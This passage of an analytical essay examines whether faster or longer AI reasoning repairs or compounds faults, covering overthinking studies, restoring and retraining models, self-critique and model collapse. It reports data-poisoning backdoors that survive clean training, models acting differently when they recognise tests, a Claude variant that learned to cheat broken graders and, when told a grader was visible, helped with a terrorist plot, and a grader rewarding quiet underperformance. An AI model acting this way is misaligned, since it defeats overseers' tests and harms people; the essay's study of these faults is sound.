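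The researchers designed these tasks to bring out the effect. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Longer reasoning also did little harm on an older set of tasks that larger models had got wrong more often than smaller ones, so reasoning for longer seems to cause different mistakes than making the network larger.

Training can stop longer reasoning from reducing accuracy, at least in some models. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound. Without training in reasoning, their accuracy fell sharply as their reasoning got longer. When the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. A version with a penalty for overthinking reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of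 reasoning.

The best models of late 2026 benefit from long reasoning in mathematics, though much less on easy questions about pictures. They might still fail the tasks from 2025, but longer thinking is not a general handicap now and may never have been one.

### Inspecting, retraining and restoring

Software can be repaired, which is the obvious reply to all these examples. An operator can test a model, retrain it or go back to an earlier version, and a fast machine can run the tests quickly. People have no method as convenient for dealing with the self-protecting ideas that Deutsch describes.

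Restoring a good earlier version, when one exists, is the most reliable repair. Xing and colleagues struggled to repair their damaged Llama by retraining, but anyone who had kept the original weights could have reloaded them in minutes. The OpenAI researcher whose project stalled made progress again after changing models. Restoring an earlier version doesn't help if the fault was there from the beginning, as when the original training data was poisoned. The operator also loses whatever the model learned after that version was saved.

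Retraining has had mixed results. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a planted fault in one of their experiments. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the attack worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. OpenAI tried a more targeted fix on Astra, subtracting the weight changes that came from one training dataset, and the gap between safety and capabilities work disappeared. This didn't identify the cause, because the gap had grown from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, a different stage of training, and another experiment failed to show that the dataset alone was responsible.

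Speed helps find a fault only if the tests can reveal it. Suppose a fault appears only after a particular phrase of ten characters, each of which could be any of 100 symbols. There are 10^20 such phrases, and a machine that tried a million a second would need about 3 million years to try them all. Inspecting the training data is a better approach. Anthropic points out that attackers have to commit to their documents before defenders start looking, which gives defenders some advantage.

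Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes inspecting models with fixed tests, records of how they behave in training and in use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore understated how often these models respect warnings, though most people would fear the opposite error. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and running the same tests a thousand times faster would not correct for that.

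### When the checker shares the fault

A fast machine could also check its own work many times before anyone sees it. Suppose a program makes 1,000 mistakes and cannot detect 100 of them. Each time it rereads its work, it catches nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes that it can detect. After three readings, about one of those 900 is left, but all 100 undetectable mistakes remain, and more rereading would not find them.

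Xing and colleagues saw something like this in their damaged Llama. When they asked it to criticise its own answers and try again, it skipped fewer steps but made more mistakes than without the criticism, because it couldn't tell what was wrong with its facts or logic. When a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the criticism instead, the answers improved with each round. After six rounds, the damaged model skipped steps about as rarely as the original. Extra rounds were worth having only when the critic was sound, and part of the improvement came from facts and reasoning that the critic supplied.

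Training on unchecked output can make a fault worse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes model collapse, in which each generation of a model learns from text that the previous one wrote and gradually loses the rarer information in the original data. If each generation kept 90% of the rare facts, 35% would be left after ten generations. A machine ten times faster would reach that point in a tenth of the time. AlphaZero avoided this when it learned from its own games, because the rules of chess stayed the same during training.

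Bad automatic grading can itself teach a model to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks it could find. Many were broken or impossible to do honestly, so cheating was often the best way to get a high score. The model learned to cheat on graded work. It behaved normally elsewhere and refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Faster training on such tasks would only have given it more practice at cheating.

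OpenAI found a milder example while investigating Astra. In some tests, a reinforcement learning grader scored quiet underperformance higher than open refusal or complete work. OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the problem.

Self-checking therefore works best when the check doesn't depend on the model's own judgement, as with a proof checker such as Lean or a well-made test of a program. Without such a check, an operator can have a different model critique the work. That helped in Xing and colleagues' experiment, but different models are not fully independent, because their developers collect text from much the same web. A few hundred poisoned documents could end up in the training data of both models.
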